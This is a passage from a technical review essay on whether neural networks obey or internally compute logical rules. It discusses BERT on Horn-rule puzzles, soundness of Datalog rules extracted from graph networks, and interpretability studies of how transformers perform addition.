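One objection is that the conditions assume much of the result. For example, parity of all the parts has a nonzero AND interaction for every set of parts, so the ban on large interactions excludes it. The group answers that the conditions are common in practice, because a well-trained network can usually recognise a partly hidden object. This is plausible for pictures but less obvious for a sentence in which masking "not" reverses the meaning.

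Another doubt is that the list of interactions is short partly because the fitting procedure searches for a short list. When both AND and OR interactions are allowed, there are about twice as many unknowns as scores, so many different combinations reproduce the network perfectly. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) describes how the method chooses among them, by splitting the score into an AND part and an OR part so that the total size of all interactions is as small as possible. However, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) used only AND interactions for its counts. The scores determine those interactions, so there was no split to choose.

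Even those counts were obtained after correcting for noise. An interaction among ten parts combines 1,024 scores with alternating signs, so an error of 0.01 in each could add up to more than 10. The method learns small adjustments to the scores that remove these effects. This is reasonable if the adjustments are noise, but the interactions then describe the adjusted scores, not the original ones, so any statement of fidelity should include the size of the adjustments.

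The group has extended the claim to language models. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) argues that a few AND and OR interactions approximate a language model's score on every masked version of a prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) relies on the same three conditions and uses interactions to study why small changes in a prompt alter the answer. In both papers, each list of interactions describes the model on only one prompt. If a network had memorised a million unrelated sentences, it might take only one interaction to describe the network on each sentence and still take a million rules to describe the whole network.

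## Whether networks trained on rule-governed data obey the rules

Medical records and tweets don't follow exact rules, so we have no particular reason to expect networks trained on them to do so. A test more favourable to rules is to train a network on problems whose correct answers come from known Horn rules, then check whether it ever breaks them. The liver-cancer network was also trained on data labelled by Horn rules, but its developers were mainly testing an extraction method. Other researchers have run the test on language models that solve logic puzzles and on networks that fill gaps in databases of facts.

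### BERT on Horn puzzles

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on short logic puzzles written in English. Each puzzle lists facts, such as "Alice is smart", and Horn rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and asks whether another adjective applies to Alice. The adjectives' ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. The rules have one to three conditions and never end in ⊥. A puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, and solving it takes up to six rounds of forward chaining.

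BERT is large enough to solve these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. The resulting 12-layer network handles chains of up to ten steps, and it got every puzzle right. If training fails to produce a network that reasons correctly, the cause can't be a lack of capacity.

Zhang and colleagues generated training puzzles in two ways. In the "rules first" method, a program draws facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. In the "answers first" method, the program first decides at random which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any puzzle, but they produce some kinds more often than others. Each training set came from 560,000 puzzles, with equal numbers at every depth from 0 to 6.

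| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

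BERT did very well on puzzles from the generator it had trained on and often little better than guessing on others. Even after it trained on both kinds, a small change to one generator brought accuracy at depth 6 down to 55.2%. Forward chaining works equally well on all of these puzzles, so BERT had learned something else. In the fourth row, accuracy rises from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, which is especially hard to reconcile with step-by-step deduction.

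BERT's function would not have been Horn even with a perfect score. Suppose the question is whether Q is true, and each fact or rule that a puzzle can list has its own input variable. The correct function accepts a puzzle that lists only the fact Q, and another that lists only the fact A and the rule A → Q. A Horn function would also have to accept their intersection, but that puzzle lists nothing, so Q doesn't follow from it. A perfect solver does obey Horn rules that go from the puzzle to the answer, such as "if the puzzle lists A and A → Q, answer yes". BERT breaks one of these rules whenever it answers "no" and Q follows from the puzzle. A wrong "yes" is also a mistake in deduction, but it breaks none of these rules.

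### The number of rules as a clue

BERT used the number of rules in a puzzle as one clue to the answer. Adding a rule can make a new conclusion provable but never makes an old one unprovable, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first set, the answer was "yes" for half of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A network can therefore do well by counting rules without applying them.

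To test whether BERT did this, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rules-first set, in which the number of rules barely helped predict the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. The network trained on the original set got 88.3% of the balanced puzzles right at depth 6, down from 95.5%. A network trained on the balanced set did better on answers-first puzzles, getting 68.1% right at depth 6 instead of 57.3%.

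So counting the rules explains less than half of the failure. A network trained on answers-first puzzles gets 99.0% of them right at that depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest of the failure to other clues, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and argue that nobody can remove them all. Among rules-first puzzles with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "yes", so balancing the answers in just that group takes at least 5.5 times as many puzzles. Holding the average rule length and the number of rules constant as well raises the share to 99.1%, and balancing then takes at least 55.6 times as many. This shows that the clues are difficult to remove, but not that BERT used all of them. BERT may also have failed because its training puzzles included too few of the kinds of proof common in the other set.

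### Longer chains in newer language models

BERT has to answer in a single pass through its layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) argues that this limits any transformer that doesn't write down its steps. Given the fact A and the rules A → B and (A ∧ B) → C, the first layer can derive only B, because deriving C requires B. The argument assumes that each layer can do only one such step, in which case a transformer can't complete a chain with more steps than it has layers. Computer scientists believe that Horn deduction is hard to split into parallel steps, but they haven't proved that it's impossible.

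Current language models can avoid this limit by writing out intermediate steps, but they too fail on long chains. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports tests of eight models on yes-or-no problems based on Prolog, a programming language built on Horn rules. Beyond depth 10, several models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, remaining highly accurate up to depth 16 and declining at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 performed similarly through depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at 22.

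Occasional slips are unlikely to explain such a sharp fall in accuracy. If a model had a fixed chance of making an error at each level of depth and guessed after that, a model that was right 95% of the time at depth 12 should be right about 91% of the time at depth 22. The fall probably has another cause, such as the growing length of the problems or the number of possible proofs to search, although the inputs were well within the lengths the models officially support.

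These problems differ from the BERT puzzles, so the scores don't directly measure progress since 2022. They show that the best models tested could apply Horn rules reliably over chains more than twice as long as any in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but no model obeyed the rules at every depth.

### Rules about any object

The rules so far concern a fixed list of true/false variables. Datalog is a language for Horn rules whose variables stand for objects, as in

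parent(x, y) ∧ parent(y, z) → grandparent(x, z)

This rule applies to any three people, including people who weren't in the training data, so it has the generality that Marcus wanted from a rule. For a fixed group of 100 people, it stands for a million ordinary Horn rules, one for each choice of x, y and z.

Datalog is well suited to describing networks that complete knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a database of facts such as capital(Oslo, Norway), and completing it means predicting the missing facts. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) defines three properties of rules extracted from such a network. The rules are sound if the network predicts everything they derive, on every database. They are complete if they derive everything the network predicts, and faithful if they are both sound and complete. A network obeys a rule without exception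 exactly when the rule is sound for it.

Tena Cucala and colleagues applied these definitions to Neural-LP, a system designed to learn rules and print them out. They proved that some Neural-LP networks have no faithful Datalog program, because their predictions depend on counting. For example, a network might predict that two people know each other if they have enough friends in common, where each common friend adds 0.5 to the score and the threshold is 0.75. This network predicts that Ann knows Dan if they have both Bob and Cal in common, but not if they have only Bob.

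An ordinary Datalog rule can check whether two people have a common friend, but not whether they have more than one. Its variables may stand for the same person, so any rule that applies when Bob and Cal are both common friends also applies when Bob is the only one. A condition that two variables stand for different people would fix this case, and later researchers added such conditions to Datalog.

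In practice, the extracted rules left most of the networks' predictions unexplained. Tena Cucala and colleagues set the extraction threshold so that every extracted rule was sound, meaning that the network also predicted every fact the rule derived. The rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts on benchmarks from two of the three sources, and typically 5% to 30% on those from the third.

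Replacing the sums inside Neural-LP with maximums made the printed rules match the network exactly, because one common friend then gives the same score as two. The altered networks completed knowledge graphs about as well as the originals.

### High accuracy without a single sound rule

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, studied a more widely used network called R-GCN. It computes its predictions as follows:

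1. Each object starts with a list of ones and zeros that record its known properties.
2. In each layer, the network computes a new list for each object from its own list and the sum of its neighbours' lists, using a separate set of weights for each type of link. Negative results become zero in the hidden layer.
3. After the last layer, the network predicts a property if the corresponding number reaches a threshold.

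To predict links as well as properties, the network also treats pairs of objects as objects.

A negative weight can make every rule for a property unsound. Suppose meeting a rule's conditions adds 3 to an object's score, each unrelated neighbour subtracts 0.1, and the threshold is 1. The network follows the rule if the object has up to 20 unrelated neighbours, but a 21st reverses the prediction. The rule still derives the fact, because its conditions don't mention those neighbours. Adding conditions to the rule doesn't help, because one can always add more neighbours. Morris and colleagues look for combinations of properties and links that can lower a score without limit. Finding one proves that no Datalog rule for that output is sound.

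They built databases with rules that should have been easy for the networks to learn. They started with WordNet, which records relations between words, and Freebase, a general collection of facts, and added everything that followed from simple rules. Some were hierarchy rules, of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), and others were symmetry rules, of the form R(x, y) → R(y, x). In the databases they called "super-hierarchy", most of the correct predictions followed from the added rules.

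The ordinary networks had no sound rules. Every output failed the test in every experiment, including one in which the networks were 99.66% accurate. Morris and colleagues rightly conclude that high accuracy doesn't mean a network has learned any sound rules, but the test is strict, because an output fails if even one of 1,000 random combinations is harmful. A network with random weights would almost certainly fail too, since about half of its weights would be negative. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training doesn't remove negative weights, even when the data give no reason to keep them. The networks may still follow the rules on nearly every database that people would build.

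### What non-negative weights change

Setting every negative weight to zero after each training step removes this problem. Adding a fact to the database can then only raise the numbers inside the network or leave them unchanged, so it never removes a prediction. Datalog rules without "not" behave the same way, because a rule whose conditions hold still applies however many other facts there are.

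This also makes soundness easy to check. To test R(x, y) → S(x, y), one runs the network on a database that contains only R(a, b) and checks whether it predicts S(a, b). A second run, on R(a, a), covers the case where x and y are the same object. Every database that meets the rule's condition contains a copy of one of these two, possibly with different object names, so if the network makes the prediction in both runs, it obeys the rule on every database.

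The table shows the accuracy Morris and colleagues measured with and without the restriction. The last column gives the share of added rules without "not" that were sound for the restricted networks. For the ordinary networks, that share was zero in every row.

| Data | Ordinary weights | Non-negative weights | Added rules that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
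| WordNet, symmetry | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| WordNet, super-hierarchy | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| Freebase, super-hierarchy | 98.9% | 99.7% | 52% |
| WordNet, hierarchy and rules with "not" | 89.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| WordNet, three-condition rules and rules with "not" | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50% |

When none of the added rules contained "not", the restriction barely reduced accuracy and often improved it. But in two of the Freebase databases, the restricted networks broke nearly half of the rules while getting at least 97% of the answers right. Suitable weights make sound rules possible and easy to verify, but training may not produce such weights.

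The restriction hurts performance a lot when the data contain exceptions. Take the rule "birds fly unless they are penguins", or (bird ∧ ¬penguin) → flies, which isn't a Horn formula. If a restricted network predicts that a bird flies, adding the fact that the bird is a penguin can't remove the prediction. The network therefore has to predict either that penguins fly too or that no birds do. On the database in the last row, restricted networks found 85% of the correct facts, but only 59% of the facts they predicted were correct. Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned the rules without their exceptions.

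They also tried removing only the smallest weights, until a chosen share of the outputs could no longer lose predictions. On the database that combined hierarchy with exceptions, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 71.1% when that share was just over a quarter, and to 69.6% when it was just over half. The percentage of added rules that were sound rose only to 8% and 30%, respectively. The fully restricted network's accuracy was 66.9%, so most of the drop came before many sound rules appeared.

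### Sound rules that make no sense

The networks in the 2024 experiments could predict a link only between objects that already shared a fact. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) removed this limit in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* by adding a function that scores any pair of objects from their two lists of numbers. They compared four such functions on databases with added rules, using networks that take the maximum over neighbours instead of the sum. For three of the functions, requiring non-negative weights lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and between 40% and 92% of the added rules were sound. For the fourth, a small neural network called NAM, accuracy fell by 17 to 24 points.

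They also proved that every network of this restricted kind that takes maximums has a Datalog program that matches it exactly. But the proof reveals a serious weakness. If such a network obeys the grandparent rule, it must also obey a more general one, such as

parent(x, u) ∧ parent(v, z) → grandparent(x, z)

According to this rule, anyone with a child is a grandparent of everyone with a parent. x's list can record that x has a child, and z's list that z has a parent, but the scoring function takes only these two lists as input, so it can't check whether x's child is z's parent. A sensible rule can therefore be sound only because the network also obeys an absurd one.

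Counting the rules a network obeys is a poor way to judge it. On the NELL benchmark, restricted networks with NAM obeyed on average 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition, but they were only 53% accurate because they predicted nearly everything. A network that predicts every possible fact obeys every Datalog rule, much as a Horn formula with no rules accepts every input.

If a network averages over neighbours, adding a fact can remove a prediction even when the weights are non-negative, because a new neighbour that lacks some property lowers the average. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that such a network can compute "at least half of the neighbours have this property", a condition that neither Datalog nor the much richer first-order logic can express.

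Of the rules without "not", these averaging networks can provably obey only very simple ones. On the WordNet database with symmetry rules, restricted networks were 100% accurate but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules each. Networks that add up neighbours' values obeyed every symmetry rule added to the same kind of database. Both were trained on the same sort of data, so the difference comes from the networks' design.

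Some of the rules that the averaging networks did obey were plainly wrong. On an artificial database about universities, one rule had no conditions and meant that everything is a publication. The averaging networks still reached 91.5% accuracy on the test set, compared with 97.1% for unrestricted networks. Morris and Horrocks rightly see this as a reason to extract sound rules, which expose errors that are not apparent from test accuracy. They can also produce a sound rule for any single prediction by describing the object's surroundings in detail. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 after Morris and Horrocks substituted simpler sound rules where they could.

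### Whether approximate rules are enough

Soundness is arguably too strict a requirement. A rule that fails only when an object has thousands of unrelated neighbours may still be a good description of a network that will never be given such an object. Many methods for explaining graph networks are supported only by evidence of approximate agreement. Morris and Horrocks point out that the logical explanations in several other papers come with such evidence but no guarantee of soundness.

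Approximate agreement between a network and a set of rules is evidence only about inputs like those tested, as the BERT experiment shows. The correct answers there come from forward chaining, so BERT's accuracy also measures how faithfully forward chaining describes BERT. At depth 6, that fidelity was 95.5% on puzzles from the training generator and 57.3% on puzzles from the other generator, although the kinds of rule and the vocabulary were the same. Small errors also build up over a chain of deductions, as when the rules for one layer of a network feed into the rules for the next.

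How precise a rule must be depends on its purpose. An approximate rule can summarise a network's usual behaviour or help a developer find a bias, but it can't support a guarantee that the network will never take some action, especially if someone can choose inputs to break the rule.

Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness, which would fall between the two standards, as future work. One option is to require a rule to hold only on databases where no object has more than a set number of links. In the example with the unrelated neighbours, the rule is sound if that limit is 20 or lower. If real objects never have more than ten links, the limit makes no practical difference, but if some have 50, the rule will fail on them however high the test accuracy was.

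## Whether language models compute by rules internally

A network's outputs can fit a rule on every input even if the network doesn't use that rule internally. A network can also use a rule internally and still break it when other parts of the network outweigh it. Tests on logic puzzles and databases therefore can't show whether a language model reaches its answers by applying rules. Researchers who look inside language models have found many parts that each roughly follow a simple rule, but the output combines the effects of many such parts and need not follow any short list of rules.

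Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. First, attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. Then a set of neurons works on each position separately, and each neuron becomes active for certain patterns in the list. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of numbers that stand for something recognisable, such as "this token is a Canadian city". They find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large set.

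### Rules about pairs of words

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that determine when an attention head turns on a feature. They used GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The activity of a feature at the current token is

the sum, over all tokens so far, of (attention weight of the token) × (value score of the token)

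with negative totals set to zero. The value score measures how much a token would raise the feature if the head gave it full attention. The attention weights depend on how well each token matches the current one, and they always add up to 1. This leads to three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule turns a feature on when one token comes anywhere before another. In "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
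- An absence rule turns a feature down when a particular token is present. "Montreal" before "speaks", for instance, makes "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often a token occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another.

Absence rules arise because tokens compete for attention. One feature in the first layer turns on at "com" if "://" came earlier, so it seems to mark the ends of web addresses. But "com" attends more to "twitter" than to "://", and the value score of "twitter" is slightly negative, so the feature stays off if the address contains "twitter". Someone who looked only at texts that turn the feature on would miss this exception.

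The weighted average also produces counting rules. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the start of the text and to each occurrence of "games", with a value score of −2 for the start and 1 for each "games". If "games" occurs c times, the average is (c − 2)/(c + 1), which is positive only when the word occurs at least three times. These numbers are invented, but GPT-2 small has a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

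With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 604 million possible input pairs. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these to 10,000 by taking the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features of the current token that attend to it most strongly. They then ranked the pairs by their weights or by their effect on a small set of training texts. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most features well. Some features need far fewer, such as one that mostly depends on "If … then". Features in later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less well.

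The test behind this conclusion is lenient. It used equal numbers of texts where the feature was most active and texts where it was off, so a rule that always predicts "on" would get an F1 score of 0.67. The test also hardly penalises rules that are too broad, because a random sample rarely includes texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this.

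Absence rules, which matter for exactly those texts, are common. Most features with a skip-gram rule also have a token that could draw attention away and lower the feature's activity. The share is smaller in the first layer, where the paper reports over a fourth in one passage and over a third in another. Only 5% to 25% of texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain the distracting token. Adding one to four copies of the token to other texts lowered the feature's activity further with each copy, so the token causes the suppression.

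A feature with several skip-gram rules generally isn't Horn, for the same reason as the loan policy that accepts either a high income or large savings. One feature turns on for "vehicle … sober" and for "truck … sober", among other pairs, but none of its rules covers "sober" alone, which is all these two pairs share.

The rule for the web-address feature, (:// ∧ com ∧ ¬twitter) → feature, isn't Horn because it has an exception, as the rule about birds and penguins does. Suppression alone is Horn, since it can be written as (twitter ∧ feature) → ⊥. Counting makes the number of rules grow in the same way as threshold units do. Expressing "at least three occurrences of 'games'" in a text of 64 tokens takes 41,664 decision rules, one for each choice of three positions.

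### Predicting the next word from the last seven

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often short word patterns account for a language model's final output, which rules about features don't show. Nguyen trained transformers from scratch and counted word sequences in their training text. One network had 160 million weights and learned from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Another had 1.4 billion weights and learned from Wikipedia.

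Each of Nguyen's rules uses up to seven of the latest tokens. Some must match exactly, others can be anything, and the rule leaves out the rest. It predicts the next token from what followed that pattern in the training text. For a story that reads "Roxy loved to", the best rule's pattern is a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". Both the rule and the network predict "play", although the story continues with "climb".

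There are 378 distinct patterns of this kind. The table shows how often the rules' top choice matched the network's, and how often the network's top choice was the actual next token.

| Compared | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Network and a single rule that uses the longest match | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Network and the best of the 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Network and the actual next token | 69.6% | 54.9% |

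The figures for the best rule overstate how well the rules predict the network's output, because Nguyen chose the rule for each token after seeing that output. Under this method, a set containing the rule "always predict X" for every token X would score 100%. To rule out this kind of trivial success, Nguyen compared all of the probabilities as well as the top choice. On TinyStories, the average difference between the best rule and the network fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Even with seven tokens, then, the best rule on average misplaced about a quarter of the probability relative to the network.

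Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation because it does not predict which rule the network will match. The first row uses a single rule, so there is no rule to choose, but that rule agrees with the network on only slightly more than half of the tokens in TinyStories. The 378 rules are also not a short summary, because each is a template that needs a table of counts from the training text. That text has 480 million tokens for TinyStories and 4.4 billion for Wikipedia.

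How well a short pattern fits the network's predictions depends on the context. Nguyen trained the TinyStories network five times, with the training text in a different order each time. Where the five networks gave similar predictions, a short pattern usually matched them well, even if the context was rare in the training text. During training, the predictions first moved towards patterns of a few tokens, then away from them towards longer ones. Increasing the network's size from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights barely changed its agreement with the patterns. Even so, Nguyen expects the best language models to go well beyond such patterns, for example when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

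### Addition by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a stricter test than ordinary text because people know short, exact rules for it. A table of sums for numbers from 0 to 300 has 90,601 entries, each a Horn rule such as (128 ∧ 46) → 174. If the numbers are first split into digits, column addition needs only 632 Horn rules: 200 for the ones, 400 for the tens and 32 for the hundreds, with extra variables for the carries.

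Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neither column addition nor a memorised table in the language models they studied. Their main example was Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so doesn't receive its digits separately. To locate the parts that do arithmetic, they ran the network on one prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced one part's output with the output it had produced for a different prompt. They judged the part important if this greatly changed the probabilities of the two prompts' answers.

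A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers. When the researchers kept only the parts they had identified and set the others to their average values, the network retained 96% of its performance. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in those later layers. For addition, most of them fell into four groups:

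- neurons that are active when a number or the result lies in some range, such as 150 to 180
- neurons that are active when it leaves a certain remainder, such as when it is even
- neurons that are active when its digits fit a pattern, such as ending in 4
- neurons that are active when the two numbers are equal

Nikankin and colleagues call these partial rules heuristics. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic, but the standard for a match was low. If a heuristic covered 100 prompts, for example, they took the 100 prompts that activated a neuron most strongly and counted a match if at least 60 of them fitted the heuristic. A neuron with no connection to evenness would already reach about 50% for "the result is even". Chance gives only about 10% for "the result ends in 4", so matches to that heuristic are stronger evidence.

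As an example of how partial rules can combine, suppose four of them apply to 128 + 46, and each adds one point to every answer that fits it. The points are invented, but the rules are of the kinds found in Llama3-8B.

| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 4 | Remainder 3 when divided by 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 164 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
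| 264 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 175 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 174 fits all four rules, and no single rule is enough to identify it. If the rule about even numbers is removed, 174 is still the best fit, but if the rule about the last digit is removed, 156 fits equally well.

The real network showed similar redundancy. Turning off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other prompts. Turning off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than turning off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. This is stronger evidence than the labels because it shows that the neurons affect the answers they should affect.

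Knowing which heuristics apply to a prompt is still not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, but total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on those prompts. A list of the rules therefore leaves out essential information about how strongly each neuron affects the output on each prompt.

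### A formula for addition on a circle

Some networks do learn a compact algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. In the version that *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and the sum starts again at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The algorithm has three steps:

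1. Turn each number a into the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies, and store the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Combine the angles for a and b with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. This gives the angle for a + b. A full turn changes nothing, so the sum wraps around automatically.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over all the frequencies. The correct answer gets 1 from every frequency, the highest value possible.

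The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. With k = 30, that answer scores only −0.10, but an answer that is off by 49 scores 0.998. When the scores for both frequencies are added, the correct answer gets 2, the answer off by one gets 0.90, and the answer off by 49 gets 0.08. An answer that is off by four still gets 1.90, so the network needs more frequencies to separate the correct answer clearly from all the others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies.

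Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the network's weights and activity and by removing individual frequencies. They found that during training the networks first memorised the examples, then gradually built the circuit for the formula, and finally removed the memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues saw no such replacement in Pythia-6.9B, a language model with public training snapshots. Its heuristics developed gradually and already accounted for most of its arithmetic in the earliest snapshot they studied.

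*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings lead networks to learn different circuits for modular addition, and that one-layer transformers use far fewer frequencies than one-layer networks without attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. It explains this by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network come to dominate because their starting weights happened to give them an advantage.

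Transformers can learn compact algorithms for ordinary addition as well as for sums that wrap around. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that they fully verified a transformer that adds multi-digit numbers, including rare edge cases. But these networks learned only arithmetic, whereas a general language model has to learn arithmetic alongside everything else.

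### Addition in Claude and Llama

General-purpose language models seem to use something between a formula and a loose collection of heuristics. In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model does two calculations in parallel. One gives a rough estimate of the sum, about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

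The part about last digits is a proper rule, (first number ends in 6 ∧ second number ends in 9) → sum ends in 5, and Claude also uses it outside written sums. The same feature is active when Claude predicts the year in a journal citation, which depends on the volume number and when the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one that adds 9 and 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the rule implies.

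When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the tracing found no such procedure. A language model's written account of its rules is therefore poor evidence of how it computes. The tracing is imperfect evidence too, because the method introduced in *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of the network with more readable parts that only approximate them.

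More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a shared addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the language model that Nikankin and colleagues studied. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. The model uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer, for all the tasks tested. These neurons fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one repeating cycle of numbers.

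Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same research by the company behind it, works through 6 + 8. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. These remainders determine only the last digit, since 4, 14 and 24 all fit them. The language model also represents numbers on a circle that repeats every 100, which can determine the rest of the sum, though Goodfire suspects that large circles are imprecise. Claude also combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum's size.

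Given this finding, a neuron that is active for sums with a particular remainder may be one component of a procedure that covers every remainder, even though it looks like a separate heuristic when we label neurons one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for such repeating patterns but considered them only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle the matter. Changing the circles changed the month that the language model outputs, but they enlarged the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete, so it is still unclear how much of Llama's addition depends on these 28 neurons in normal use.

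### Readable parts and their sum

Even if every heuristic neuron followed its rule perfectly, their combined effect might have no short description. The model chooses the answer with the highest total support. Comparing 174 with 164 therefore means checking whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold, and a threshold on only 21 equally weighted conditions can require 352,716 rules. Llama3-8B has thousands of important neurons for addition, with unequal strengths. The list of active heuristics may be manageable for a single addition problem, like the short lists of AND and OR interactions for single inputs, but other problems involve other neurons.

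The algorithm for modular addition also adds up support for each answer. It is easy to summarise because one formula determines all the contributions, and the formula can be checked on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. So a weighted sum can have a short description, though the description may have to be a formula instead of a list of rules.

How a network computes its answers also doesn't determine how many rules are needed to describe them. If Llama3-8B added every pair of numbers up to 300 correctly, the 632 Horn rules for column addition would describe its answers exactly, however many heuristics produced them. But it makes mistakes, and each one that follows no pattern needs its own exception. Finding those mistakes requires either testing every pair or understanding the heuristics well enough to calculate which pairs give a wrong answer more support than the right one.
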